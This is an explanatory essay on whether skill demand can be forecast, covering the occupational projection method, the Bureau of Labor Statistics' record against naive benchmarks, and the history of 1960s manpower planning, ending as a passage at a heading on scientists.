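# Can People Anticipate Which Skills Will Matter? The Record and Limits of Long-Range Skill Forecasting

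## What is a forecast of skill demand, and how is one made?

A forecast of skill demand is an estimate of how much of a learned ability employers will want to hire at a future date. Governments have published such estimates since the mid-twentieth century. The United States published its first *Occupational Outlook Handbook* in 1949 to help war veterans find civilian careers (Dickerson and Wilson, 2017, *How Should We Consider Future Skills Demand?*), and most rich countries now have something similar. Students, careers advisers, and the colleges and ministries that decide which courses to run all use the forecasts. People have long disputed whether the forecasts deserve that trust. One view, at least as old as the American philosopher John Dewey, is that nobody can know what work a child will end up doing, so schools should put adaptability (the ability to learn new work quickly and cheaply)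 ahead of the needs of the moment.

The time spans are long. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 22 in 2043. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) puts the average normal retirement age for people who began their careers in 2024 at about 66, and at 70 or more in Denmark, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Under those rules, the child would work until about 2087, or into the 2090s in those five countries. Even people who started work at 22 in 2024 will typically retire in the late 2060s, according to Euronews' *Retirement ages today vs the future* (2026).

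A nurse takes three years to train and a hospital consultant up to fifteen, and The King's Fund's *Securing the NHS workforce for the future* warns that new technology may make some of their skills redundant before they start work. The time needed to build a course and train someone is called the lead time. It sets a minimum for the forecast's horizon, which is the gap between making the forecast and the date it is about. A forecast meant to guide the training of consultants has to reach fifteen years ahead, but the official American projections reach only ten.

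Looking at today's wages does not avoid the problem because, as Dickerson and Wilson point out, the usual figures on what a qualification is worth describe people who earned it years ago. A college that keeps its courses unchanged is also, in effect, forecasting that employers will go on wanting the same skills.

### What exactly is the forecast about?

A task is a unit of work, such as taking a blood sample or reconciling an account. A skill is a learned ability to perform tasks of some kind. An occupation is a group of jobs whose main tasks are much alike. The three can change separately, so an occupation can survive while the skills in it change. *How to Forecast Skills in Demand*, a primer by the Canadian economists Bonen and Loree, gives the example of administrative assistants, who in the 1980s mostly answered and directed telephone calls and now also prepare budgets and memos on a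 computer.

Statisticians cannot count a skill such as listening the way they count nurses, so forecasters use proxies, usually occupation or qualification. Dickerson and Wilson criticize both. Occupational categories are easy to survey but static. People gain most qualifications before they start work, academic qualifications are only loosely related to what the job involves, and employers sometimes ask for a higher certificate when the work has not changed.

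Demand also differs from requirement, though public debate often confuses the two. Skill demand is how much of a skill employers will hire at a given wage. If engineers become more expensive, firms hire fewer of them and give some of their work to technicians. Economists measure how readily firms do this by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio of one kind of worker to another falls when the first kind's relative wage rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent rise in engineers' relative pay cuts the ratio of engineers to technicians by about 20 percent.

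A requirement is how much of a skill planners judge a country ought to have, regardless of what employers would pay for. In the classic statement of the idea, Herbert Parnes, who adapted the method for the OECD in the 1960s, called it "more a technological than an economic one" (quoted in Hughes 1993, *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries*). Parnes accepted that firms can produce the same output with different mixes of workers, but argued that output per worker rises mainly because production techniques change, and that the technique dictates the mix of workers, at least in broad categories. In effect, this sets the elasticity of substitution between types of workers at or near zero. "The country needs 10,000 more engineers" is a requirement, and becomes a statement about demand only when someone adds the wage at which firms would hire them.

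Most official figures are projections, which calculate what follows if stated assumptions hold, rather than predictions of what will happen. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics released its figures for 2025 to 2035 in August, and the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026) describes them as "not intended to be a forecast of what the future will be". The bureau assumes full employment in the target year and technological progress at its historical pace. It acknowledges that its methods would probably not give reasonable results if technology advanced much faster than before, and that artificial intelligence has raised that prospect. It kept the historical pace because it has no data on which industries would gain most.

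But the same note says that students use the projections to choose careers and state agencies use them to decide which training to fund. Someone who picks a course because of a projection is treating the projection as a prediction, so it is fair to check whether it came true.

The assumptions also limit what people can learn from the figures. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, lists three questions for a skills forecast: where the jobs will be, what that implies for occupations and qualifications, and whether supply will meet the need. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the American figures assume a labour market in balance, so they can't be used to answer the third question by predicting a shortage or surplus.

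### Three ways of making one

The most common method is to forecast employment in each occupation and then look up the skills that go with it. Its great advantage is that censuses and labour surveys have counted occupations for decades. Analysts take the skills from a reference table such as O*NET, an American database that rates 35 skills by importance and level for 923 occupations. Active listening is the top-rated skill for registered nurses, so if nursing grows, the forecast demand for active listening grows too. The weakness, Bonen and Loree explain, is that the table stays fixed. If every occupation that now uses digital skills grows by 10 percent, the forecast demand for digital skills must also grow by 10 percent. The method captures people moving between occupations but misses changes in the skills used within each one. In *Future skills projections and analysis*, a review of more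 than 70 forecasts for the British government, Pullen (2024) found that few tried to model change within occupations, although such change is crucial to understanding how automation and AI affect work.

Job advertisements show that change more directly. Software sorts the text of online postings into categories of skill, and analysts extend the trends. The data are detailed and nearly current, with more than two million postings a year in Canada alone. They are also incomplete, because employers leave out skills they think are obvious. Bonen and Loree note that only 19 percent of Canadian postings for economists in 2019 mentioned Microsoft Excel. White-collar jobs are also overrepresented. The industry body Engineering UK has used machine learning to project past trends in advertisements. Pullen expects this approach to miss changes in the demand for communication or teamwork, since job descriptions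 tend to mention those skills in much the same words whatever the real need. The records are also short, and Bonen and Loree would like them to span at least one full business cycle before anyone builds a standard forecast on them.

Forecasters can also survey employers, asking how many workers of each kind they expect to hire and adding up the answers. Hughes points out that firms make inconsistent assumptions about how much the economy will grow, and that some answer far more carefully than others. Three rivals may each plan to expand at the others' expense, in which case their plans cannot all come true. Planners have mostly used such surveys for short-term forecasts.

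Expert judgement is the only one of the three methods that can easily allow for changes that do not yet show up in the data. Typically, a panel judges whether a small set of occupations will grow or shrink, and an algorithm extends those judgements to other occupations with similar skills. The result can be no better than the panel's judgements, though, and Bonen and Loree do not think it strictly counts as a forecast, because the algorithm only generalises a few opinions.

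All of these methods start from a fixed list of skills, so they cannot forecast demand for a skill that isn't on it. A list drawn up before the web existed, for example, had no entry for web design.

### The occupational method, link by link

Official forecasters mostly use the occupational method, with expert judgement mixed in, and its frame has lasted remarkably well. Hughes traces it to the 1950s. The American version has kept the same basic procedure since the late 1970s, according to the methods handbook for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections*. In its full form, which runs through to qualifications, the calculation is a product of five terms:

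*workers with a qualification = total output × the industry's share of output × workers per unit of output × the occupation's share of the industry's workers × the qualification's share of the occupation*

In symbols, for industry *i*, occupation *j* and qualification *k*, with output *X* and labour *L*:

*L*ᵢⱼₖ = *X* × (*X*ᵢ / *X*) × (*L*ᵢ / *X*ᵢ) × (*L*ᵢⱼ / *L*ᵢ) × (*L*ᵢⱼₖ / *L*ᵢⱼ)

Each term cancels part of the next, so the equation is true of any economy in any year. The forecast depends entirely on the future values people choose for the terms.

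The first step is to project total output. The American statisticians take a population projection, multiply the number of people in each age group by the proportion likely to be in the labour force, and feed the result into a model of the whole economy.

Forecasters divide output among industries by estimating what households, firms and governments will buy and tracing each purchase back to its producers. If a customer pays $20 for a sweater and the shop's markup is $10, half the money counts as output of the textile industry and half as output of retailing. Some goods, such as the steel in a car, are sold to other industries and never appear as a final sale. Forecasters count these with an input-output table, which records what industries buy from one another.

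Labour-saving technology enters the forecast through the number of workers needed per unit of output. The bureau estimates this number for each industry from the past relation between hours worked, output, wages and prices, with a time trend to represent technical change. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the full-employment assumption means that output would rise by the same proportion and the projected number of jobs would stay the same. Only uneven gains change the employment figures, and the bureau says it has no data on those.

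Analysts then project each industry's staffing pattern, the share of its workers in each occupation. They start from a large survey of employers and adjust the shares where they find convincing evidence of change, such as a machine taking over a task or work moving from one occupation to another. The shares must add up to 100 percent, so raising one means lowering others.

The step from occupations to qualifications is the least exact, because people enter many occupations with different levels of education. Hughes describes how the early planners dealt with this by assuming a proportion of workers at each level, based partly on the credentials of people already in the job.

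Here is the whole chain for nurses in a small country. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes for simplicity that all the nurses work in health care.

| | Base year | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 400 billion | 500 billion |
| Health care's share of output | 7.5% | 8% |
| *Health care output* | *30 billion* | *40 billion* |
| Workers per million of output | 10 | 9 |
| *Health care workers* | *300,000* | *360,000* |
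| Nurses' share of those workers | 30% | 30% |
| *Nurses* | *90,000* | *108,000* |
| Share of nurses with a degree | 60% | 75% |
| *Nurses with a degree* | *54,000* | *81,000* |

The number of nurses rises by 20 percent and the number with degrees by 50 percent. Most of the second increase comes from the assumption that the share of nurses with degrees will rise from 60 to 75 percent. If the share stayed at 60 percent, the country would need 64,800 graduates, not 81,000. The share may rise because hospitals need more highly trained nurses, or because universities turn out more graduates and hospitals hire them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and an error in any of the five terms carries directly into the result.

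Growth is also a poor guide to how many people to train. If half of today's nurses retire or change occupation over the decade, the country must fill 45,000 places on top of the 18,000 new ones. According to the American handbook, departures create many more openings than growth does in most occupations, so even a shrinking occupation may need many trainees.

To get from occupations to skills, suppose that telephone sales is the only other occupation in the country that relies heavily on active listening, and that it falls from 60,000 workers to 42,000. The two occupations together employ 150,000 people at both the start and the end, so the forecast demand for active listening is flat. It would be flat even if every nurse came to spend twice as long listening to patients.

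### Why "about right" is not a test

If the country has 105,000 nurses at the end of the ten years, the projection of 108,000 will have missed by less than 3 percent. Most people would call that about right, but judging the model also requires knowing how close someone could have come without it.

A forecast can be judged against a naive benchmark, a simple rule that a useful forecast must beat. One such rule is that every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. Suppose the country had 4 million jobs in the base year, of which nurses held 2.25 percent, and the forecasters expected 4.6 million jobs ten years later. The rule then predicts 103,500 nurses, an error of under 1.5 percent, which is smaller than the model's error.

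Accurate forecasts are often easy to make in this field. Dickerson and Wilson observe that trends in British occupational shares seem to have been quite stable, even through the 2008 financial crisis, and when little changes, almost any method comes close. But a forecast that misses by 20 percent in a decade of upheaval is still useful if the simple rule would have missed by 40 percent.

In a fair comparison, the model and the simple rule use the same total for all jobs, and neither uses information from after the forecast date. Bonen and Loree ask for out-of-sample tests, meaning tests on years left out when the model was built. The choice of rule also matters, because a model may be more accurate than a rule that assumes nothing changes but less accurate than one that assumes each occupation continues its recent trend. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses naive models, among other measures,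 to evaluate its past projections.

Many popular claims about future skills are too vague to test. Bonen and Loree remark that even a correct forecast of rising demand for "verbal communication" is of little use until someone specifies what a worker with that skill can do in a job. The forecast would also need a quantity and a date before anyone could check it against a benchmark.

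## How accurate are official ten-year job projections?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) offers the best evidence, because it has published numerical projections since 1960 and later checks many of them. The newest check is its April 2026 *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24. BLS got the direction of change right for 86 percent of occupational groups, but it projected that total employment would grow by 6.5 percent, about half the actual 12.9 percent.

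A student choosing between nursing and bookkeeping can live with an error in the total if the forecast gets the mix of jobs right. BLS tests the mix by comparing shares. For each occupation it takes the gap between the projected and the actual share of all jobs, ignores the sign, and adds up the gaps:

*error* = Σ | *projected share*ᵢ − *actual share*ᵢ |

Across 820 detailed occupations the error came to 19.6 percentage points. The naive benchmark, which holds every occupation at its 2014 share, had an error of 21.1. For the 22 major groups into which those occupations fall, such as production or healthcare support, the errors were 9.6 and 11.5. The improvement is the part of the naive error that the model removed:

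- Detailed occupations: (21.1 − 19.6) / 21.1 = 7 percent
- Major groups: (11.5 − 9.6) / 11.5 = 17 percent

A job projected in the wrong occupation counts as two errors, one too many there and one too few where it belongs, so halving the total error gives the share of jobs misplaced. The model, which projects output, industries and staffing patterns, misplaced 9.8 percent of jobs, compared with a little over 10.5 percent for the naive rule that nothing would change. In an economy of about 170 million jobs, the difference is roughly 1.3 million.

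BLS was more accurate than the naive rule in 475 of 820 occupations and less accurate in the rest. Most of the net gain among the major groups came from healthcare practitioners, production workers and office staff. BLS projected the healthcare practitioners' share almost exactly. It also deserves some credit for the other two groups, but their shares had been falling since at least 2000, and extending that trend might have predicted the declines too.

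BLS's *Methods of Projections Evaluation* describes trend lines as the benchmark for industries and the labour force but uses only the no-change rule for occupations, so BLS does not report how well past trends would have predicted occupational employment. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005), an outside evaluation that BLS commissioned, tested both rules against the BLS projections for 1988–2000. For nine major occupational groups, the halved errors were 2.1 for BLS, 3.1 for the no-change rule and 4.5 for a rule that continued each group's past trend. For industries, the trend rule did about as well as BLS, identifying 13 of the 20 fastest growers while BLS identified 12. Stekler and Thomas concluded that in most cases BLS was about as accurate as simple extrapolation.

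Results for other decades are similar. For 2008–18, BLS reported a direction score of 78 percent and an error of 14.7, against 15.8 for the naive rule. For 2012–22, it reported a direction score of 77 percent and an error of 17.1, against 17.8. The table also includes the two earlier evaluations, for 2004–14 and 2006–16. According to BLS, the recession of 2007–09 pulled total growth far below the projections for both periods.

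| Decade | Total growth, projected / actual | Direction right | Faster-than-average growth identified | Error, detailed occupations, BLS / naive | Improvement | Error, major groups, BLS / naive | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–14 | 13.0% / 3.4% | 82% | 58% | 13.6 / 15.6 | 13% | 5.3 / 9.5 | 44% |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% / 3.6% | 78% | 57% | 14.5 / 15.8 | 8% | 6.7 / 9.6 | 30% |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% / 6.7% | 78% | 52% | 14.7 / 15.8 | 7% | 8.1 / 9.4 | 14% |
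| 2012–22 | 10.8% / 13.2% | 77% | 67% | 17.1 / 17.8 | 4% | 8.7 / 10.1 | 14% |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% / 12.9% | 86% | not reported | 19.6 / 21.1 | 7% | 9.6 / 11.5 | 17% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, so the falling improvement may not reflect a decline in forecasting skill. The decades overlap, so one recession affects three of them. For 2012–22, BLS dropped every occupation whose official definition had changed, while for 2014–24 it converted the old definitions into the new ones and kept all the occupations. Dropping the redefined occupations probably removed some of the hardest cases, since statisticians revise definitions partly to capture new kinds of work. BLS did not evaluate 2010–20, because of the pandemic's effect on the 2020 data.

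### Most occupations grow anyway

The direction scores are less impressive than they look. Four of the 22 major groups shrank between 2014 and 2024, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right 82 percent of the time.

The same calculation can be done for detailed occupations in an older set of projections. *The quality of BLS projections* (Rosenthal, 1999), a historical review by the BLS official then in charge of the programme, reports that BLS got the direction right for 252 of 348 occupations in 1984–95, or 72 percent. Of the 96 it got wrong, 80 shrank when BLS had projected growth, and 16 grew when it had projected decline. BLS had projected only 39 declines, so at most 23 of those were correct. At most 103 occupations therefore shrank, and predicting growth for all 348 would have been right for at least 245 of them, or 70 percent.

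Relative growth is both harder to predict and more useful to someone choosing a career. In the four evaluations that report it, BLS was right about which occupations would outgrow the economy 52 to 67 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020), an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found that the projections explained 16 percent of the variation in growth between occupations for 2000–10 and about 26 percent for 2010–19. BLS had expected the number of telemarketers to rise by 7 percent in the 2010s, but it fell by almost half.

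Most students see these projections only as phrases in the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, not as percentages. The 1990–91 edition sorted occupations into six classes, from "decline" to "much faster than average". BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003) compared those phrases with what happened to 338 occupations. The phrase was right for 87 of them and one class off for another 100. It was three or more classes off for 77, including 12 that BLS expected to grow much faster than average but that declined, or the reverse. Stekler and Thomas found that only six of the 20 occupations BLS listed as the fastest growing for the same period belonged on the list.

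An occupation near the top of the projected growth rankings is more likely to grow than one near the bottom, but the order of two occupations in the middle is a very weak guide to which will grow faster.

### Do the projections help with skills?

BLS also groups its occupational errors by the education each occupation typically requires. This doesn't measure whether BLS foresaw the demand for graduates, because errors in opposite directions are added together instead of offsetting each other. For 2014–24, the rows add up to the same 19.6 and 21.1. If BLS had projected 100,000 too many accountants and 100,000 too few software developers, the errors would cancel out in the total number of graduate jobs, but the row for bachelor's degrees would still count both. BLS does not publish a score for how well it projected the education mix.

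The rows can still show for which kinds of training the projections beat the naive rule. These are the improvements in the two latest evaluations, with a minus sign where the naive rule did better:

| Typical education for the occupation | 2012–22 | 2014–24 |
|---|---|---|
| No formal credential | 6% | 7% |
| High school diploma | 5% | 8% |
| Some college, no degree | 35% | 59% |
| Certificate below degree level | −10% | −7% |
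| Associate's (two-year) degree | 3% | 0% |
| Bachelor's degree | 2% | 6% |
| Master's degree | 12% | 15% |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 3% | −8% |

Several of the classes are so small that a few hundredths of a percentage point can change their figures a lot, so the big gain for "some college" means little. But there is no sign here that the projections do best where people must commit to years of study. Certificate courses are a particular worry because colleges can open and close them in response to a forecast. For the occupations those courses lead to, the naive rule was more accurate than the projections in both decades, and in 2004–14 as well. The steadiest gains, between 11 and 18 percent in all five evaluations, are in occupations that people learn over some months on the job. Those workers need a ten-year forecast least because they train after they are hired.

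Specialised training also tends to lead to small occupations, which are the hardest to project. Rosenthal reports that the 1984–95 employment projections were off by an average of 12 percent for occupations with more than half a million workers and 29 percent for those with fewer than 100,000.

None of these evaluations tests predictions about skills. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assigns each occupation an education level at the start of the decade, so the scores don't reflect later increases in the education employers ask for or changes in the work done under the same job title. BLS first published ratings of the skills each occupation needs with its 2023–33 projections, so nobody can check those ratings against a full decade until 2033.

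### The missed rise of skilled work

The worst known failure was in projecting the balance between skilled and unskilled work, which matters more to an education ministry than the outlook for any single occupation. In August 1981 BLS projected that professional, technical and managerial jobs would supply 28 percent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990, and that machine operators, labourers, farm workers and service workers would supply 34 percent. Some analysts relied partly on these figures to predict that technology would increase low-skilled work relative to skilled work.

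Bishop and Carter (1991), in *How Accurate Are Recent BLS Occupational Projections?*, found that, contrary to the projection, the skilled group had supplied 52 percent of the growth by 1989 and the less skilled group 9 percent. BLS had expected the number of managers to grow by 20 percent, but it grew by 57 percent. It had expected 14 percent more machine operators, but their number fell by 10 percent. Some of the gap depends on which survey is used. Bishop and Carter used a survey of households, and in BLS's survey of employers the error for professional and technical jobs combined disappears. The large overestimate for low-skilled jobs appears in both surveys.

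Bishop and Carter traced much of the problem to staffing patterns, the shares of an industry's workers in each occupation. BLS had just switched from the census to a new survey of employers. In 1981 it had only one round of that survey for most states and industries, which is not enough to show a trend, so it mostly assumed that staffing patterns would stay the same. Under that assumption, all occupations within an industry grow at the same rate. Measured from 1980, the average error in an occupational group's growth was 13.3 percentage points for BLS and 13.6 for a naive rule under which every group grew at the same rate.

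Simply extending past trends would have been far more accurate. Bishop and Carter took the rate at which each group's share of jobs had changed between 1972 and 1980 and extended it for nine years. The average error fell to 6.5 points. That figure makes the method look a little better than it was, because unemployment was high in 1980, which raises the share of professional jobs and happened to push the trend lines in the right direction. When they corrected for unemployment, the error rose to 8.4 points, still well below BLS's. BLS's own projections for the 1970s had relied on trends of this kind and had beaten the equal-growth rule by 59 percent for 1966–75 and 45 percent for 1970–80.

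Extrapolating past trends does not solve the problem, though, as the 1988–2000 results show. Even for the 1980s, Bishop and Carter's extrapolations missed the slowdown in clerical work that came with the microcomputer, because businesses had bought only 600,000 of the machines by 1980, too few to affect the earlier trend. Population figures can also mislead forecasters when people change their behaviour. BLS projected a fall in the number of college teachers during the 1980s because the population aged 18 to 24 was shrinking. According to Rosenthal, colleges then enrolled more older students and a larger proportion of young people, and the number of teachers rose.

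Rosenthal compared four sets of BLS projections for detailed occupations, the earliest for 1960–75 and the last for 1984–95, and concluded that accuracy had not improved, even though BLS had acquired better data and more elaborate models. The average errors were 21, 22, 21 and 24 percent. BLS did become less reluctant to project declines, with 39 in the 1984–95 set and 125 in the 1996–2006 set. For detailed occupations, BLS beat the no-change rule by 9 percent in 1988–2000 and has beaten it by 4 to 13 percent since.

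### Right direction, wrong size

BLS also tends to project too little change. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found that the projections often get the direction right but have underestimated the total change in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. In the most striking case, BLS projected that the number of data scientists would grow by 23 percent, and it grew by 553 percent, although there were early signs of demand. No plausible correction would bring the actual growth near 23 percent, but the exact figure is uncertain because the official classification did not give data scientists their own category until its 2018 revision, so any earlier starting number is a reconstruction.

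Heppner also points to retail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projected that the number of retail salespersons would rise from 4.6 million in 2014 to 4.9 million in 2024, almost exactly in line with total employment, but the number fell. BLS has also underestimated growth. Torpey's *The 2006–16 projections*, a BLS article for career-seekers, looked at eight occupations that BLS had expected to grow rapidly. All eight grew even faster than projected, in a decade when total employment grew far more slowly.

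Some of this caution is good forecasting. A forecaster who can explain only part of an outcome should make guesses that vary less than the outcomes, since the best guess about the effect of an unknown cause is zero. The spread of the guesses should equal the spread of the outcomes times the square root of the share of variation explained. Using Atalay's share of 26 percent for 2010–19, the projections should vary about half as much as actual growth rates, and using the 16 percent for 2000–10, about 40 percent as much. Real changes would then look two to two and a half times as large as the projected ones, even if BLS had made perfect use of what it knew. That is close to Heppner's factor, although the two measure change differently.

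But the error can't come only from projecting changes that were too small. If every projected change in share had been in the right direction but only a half or a third of the actual size, BLS would have removed between a third and a half of the naive error. For detailed occupations, it removed between 4 and 13 percent. Many shares must therefore have moved in the opposite direction from the projection. The usual direction score doesn't show this because it is based on the number of jobs rather than shares. If an occupation grows by 2 percent while total employment grows by 13 percent, its share falls, but a forecast of growth still counts as correct.

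A cautious single number omits the range of possible outcomes. A student might reasonably take a chance on data science if a projection of 23 percent growth came with a warning that the actual figure could be negative or several hundred percent. Heppner recommends publishing such ranges. BLS used to issue high-growth and low-growth versions alongside its main projection, but it dropped them with the 1996–2006 set. Rosenthal explains that few people used them, and that some who did mistook them for a margin of error, when they described economies with different assumptions.

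### The full-employment defence

BLS says that its projections describe an economy at full employment and do not try to predict recessions. This is a fair response to criticism of its total growth projection for 2004–14, since nobody can time a recession ten years ahead. It is a weaker defense of errors in the mix of jobs. Recessions do change the mix, hitting blue-collar work hardest, but they affect the accuracy of the naive rule too. The error in shares was also larger for the decade ending in 2022 than for any of the three earlier decades in the table, even though unemployment in 2022 was lower than BLS had projected.

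The pandemic is a better excuse for the errors in the last two rows. Still, in all five decades the United States went through either the 2007–09 recession or the pandemic, rather than the smooth path to full employment that the projections assume. A working life of more than forty years will probably include several such shocks.

A projected total can also be accurate because errors in its assumptions cancel out. BLS projected a labour force of 141.1 million for 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. Stekler and Thomas showed that the Census Bureau had underestimated the population, while BLS had overestimated the share of people who would work. Applied to the true population, BLS's participation rates would have produced a labour force of 144.7 million.

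BLS now advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of projected changes rather than their exact values. This advice is sensible but of limited help, because almost anyone can predict the direction correctly, and BLS has scored between 52 and 67 percent on relative growth.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, a BLS factsheet from August 2026, explains that analysts generally adjust for new technology conservatively, where there is convincing evidence of a change. It says the assumption that technology will progress as it did in the past is generally strong, partly because employers take time to work out how to use new tools. Past projections offer some support for this caution. Several of the errors in the 1988–2000 projections arose because BLS expected automation that did not arrive, and the occupations concerned grew more than it had projected.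 But the same caution means that the projections will be late to reflect a technology that spreads quickly, as they were with the microcomputer.

For decades the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has had to measure its projections against naive rules because nobody else published comparable ones. That has begun to change. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* presents forecasts pooled from many people's predictions, which put total American employment about 3 percent lower by 2035. BLS projects growth of 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, so whoever evaluates its projection will have a rival forecast to compare it with.

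## What happened when governments trained people to match a forecast?

The American projections are only advice, which students can ignore without penalty. A government that uses a forecast to set the number of university places takes a bigger risk, because an error affects thousands of people at once and may go unnoticed until they graduate. Six Mediterranean governments agreed to plan their schools this way in the 1960s. In the United States, forecasters warned that the country was training too many doctors and, a few years later, too few scientists.

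### Planning schools from a growth target

The OECD's Mediterranean Regional Project covered Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Its forecasts ran from 1960 to 1975, according to Hughes (1994) in *An overview of occupational forecasting in OECD countries*. Willems (1996), in *Manpower Forecasting and Modelling Replacement Demand*, traces the project to the idea, then new in economics, that schooling is an investment that raises a country's output. On this view, planners could choose a growth rate and calculate the schooling it required.

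Parnes's method used much the same chain of multiplication as official forecasters use today, but it began with a target instead of a prediction. Suppose a government wants its chemical industry to produce 10 billion a year by 1975 and expects each worker to produce 100,000. The industry will then need 100,000 workers. If 3 percent must be engineers, it will need 3,000 engineers. If it is on course to have only 2,000, the universities must train 1,000 more. The planners then calculated how many students had to enrol, how many teachers and buildings they would need, and what it would cost each year.

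The 3 percent is the least reliable number here. Parnes suggested extending past trends or copying the mix of occupations in a more advanced country or firm, on the theory that the mix helped explain its success. But a rich country may employ many engineers because it can afford them. Parnes also admitted that basing future schooling on the education of current workers in each job treats the existing match between education and jobs as ideal, which it generally isn't.

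Wages appear nowhere in the calculation. Leaving them out does no harm if the elasticity of substitution is zero, so that firms cannot make chemicals with fewer engineers at any price. Otherwise a rise in engineers' pay can close a gap, and the rise needed is roughly:

*percentage rise in engineers' relative pay = percentage gap / elasticity of substitution*

Say the plan calls for 20 percent more engineers per technician than the country will have. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent rise in engineers' relative pay closes the gap. With an elasticity of 0.5, it takes 40 percent. As the elasticity approaches zero, the required rise grows without limit, and the country must either train more engineers or give up its growth target. The case for planning therefore depended heavily on the elasticity, which the planners had assumed.

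The evidence on that number is poor. Hughes cites a 1976 survey of studies of manufacturing in developing countries, which found elasticities between 0 and 2, with a mean of 0.95, and takes this as a sign that employers have rather limited scope to substitute one skill for another. But those studies measured how readily firms replace one factor of production, such as labour, with another, such as machinery, not one kind of worker with another. A mean of 0.95 is also far from zero. At that elasticity, a pay rise of about 21 percent would close the gap in the example.

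### How the plans turned out

The economist Robinson Hollister evaluated the project for the OECD in 1967. A country may need more graduates because it has more workers, because employment shifts toward occupations that use graduates, or because the same occupations come to use more of them. The planners had designed their method around the second cause, but Hollister found that the third mattered most.

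That result can be read in the same two ways as the rising share of nurses with degrees in the earlier example. If employers were hiring whoever the schools produced, a ministry could not use a forecast of "requirements" to decide how many places to open. The evidence did not show which reading was right, and Hollister wrote of "basic doubts" about the approach. It was also unclear whether the plans had changed what students did, because nobody knew how many would have enrolled without them.

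Bashir Ahamad and Mark Blaug followed in 1973 with a review of ten forecasting studies from eight countries, including Canada, France, India and Nigeria. They pointed out that planners need long-range forecasts because schools take years to change, but that forecasts become less accurate over longer periods. Willems calls this the paradox of manpower planning.

The errors were large even in countries with long experience of collecting statistics. Hughes reports that two sets of Canadian projections, for 1961–71 and 1967–75, missed by an average of 10 and 12 percent across a dozen broad occupational groups, with worst misses of 46 and 40 percent. French projections for 1966–70, only four years ahead, missed by an average of about 10 percent across 105 occupations. Hughes gives no naive benchmark for any of these projections, so the figures don't show whether a simple rule would have done better.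 Errors of this size still matter to a ministry deciding how many engineers to train, even if no one could have avoided them.

African governments had an easier forecast to make at first. According to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Manpower planning*, they wrote almost all their plans of the early 1960s during acute shortages, when they urgently wanted to replace expatriates in senior posts. Those posts already existed and had salaries attached, so planners could count them, and the number of workers they estimated were needed was close to the number employers would hire. Counting posts was less suitable once Africans held them. Richard Jolly and Christopher Colclough, who reviewed the African plans in 1972, thought that planners had probably concentrated on the output of schools and universities, which was easy to count, at the expense of training and informal education.

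The 1973 oil crisis then threw off the French and West German projections, and governments began to distance themselves from the forecasts. The French planning commission stopped comparing supply and demand for each occupation in its plan for 1976–80, and left occupational projections out of the next plan. Hughes attributes the retreat partly to politics, since some governments wanted to be able to disown the figures. Demand for forecasts stayed strong, so governments commissioned them from independent institutes. Forecasters also became less ambitious, and offered guidance to students and officials instead of setting enrolment targets.

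### Should governments stop forecasting?

The economist George Psacharopoulos argued in 1991 that governments should watch the labour market and respond to changes in it instead of trying to forecast them. Many countries had planned their manpower for decades, and unemployment among school-leavers had got worse. He suggested that it might have been lower if nobody had tried to forecast at all.

Governments can also choose which courses to expand by calculating the rate of return on each kind of education. Analysts estimate how much more its graduates earn over their lives, subtract the cost of the course and the wages students give up while studying, and recommend expanding the courses that pay. Unlike a manpower plan, this method takes account of wages, and a ministry that uses it to decide whether to train 10,000 engineers has to consider what they would cost and what they would add. But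 it relies on the earnings of people who trained years ago. Calculations that favoured primary schooling, for instance, used the wages of people who went to school when far fewer children did. A ministry that expands a course on this basis is also making a crude forecast that new graduates will earn as much as earlier ones did when they were scarce.

The point about unemployment is also weaker than it sounds, because school-leavers' prospects depend on population growth, the economy and much else. Neither Psacharopoulos nor Hollister knew what would have happened without the plans.

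Claudio de Moura Castro gave the best-known reply. Moura Castro agreed that most training is short and that there is no reason to guess the demand for plumbers or welders ten years from now. But training a nuclear engineer takes ten years, plus the time needed to set up the courses. A country that waited for nuclear engineers' salaries to rise sharply before building the facilities "would be in trouble".

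The two were closer than the exchange suggests. In a 1981 study of Indonesia's energy sector, Psacharopoulos had accepted that forecasts could help with narrow technical specialties that other workers cannot easily fill. He explained that they would not work for accountants, because accountants trained for the energy industry might take jobs elsewhere, and the industry could hire accountants from other sectors or reorganise the work to need fewer. By this reasoning, forecasts help only with the fairly small number of occupations in which training is slow and substitutes are scarce.

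Even for those occupations, Moura Castro showed only that a forecast is needed, and the Ahamad and Blaug paradox still applies. The nuclear engineer is a favourable example because the government often decides how many reactors to build. It can then match training to its construction plans, and its forecast will be accurate as long as it follows them. Where employers or customers determine demand, a ten-year course still requires a ten-year forecast, even if nobody can make a good one.

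*Manpower planning in a market economy with labor market signals*, a World Bank paper by Van Adams, Middleton and Ziderman, argued that planners should become labour market analysts who inform students' choices, help training systems run better and look for obstacles to competition. This is sensible for welders, but the proposal leaves open what to do about nuclear engineers.

Scientists and doctors both take a long time to train, which makes them a good test of Moura Castro's argument.

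### The missing 675,000 scientists

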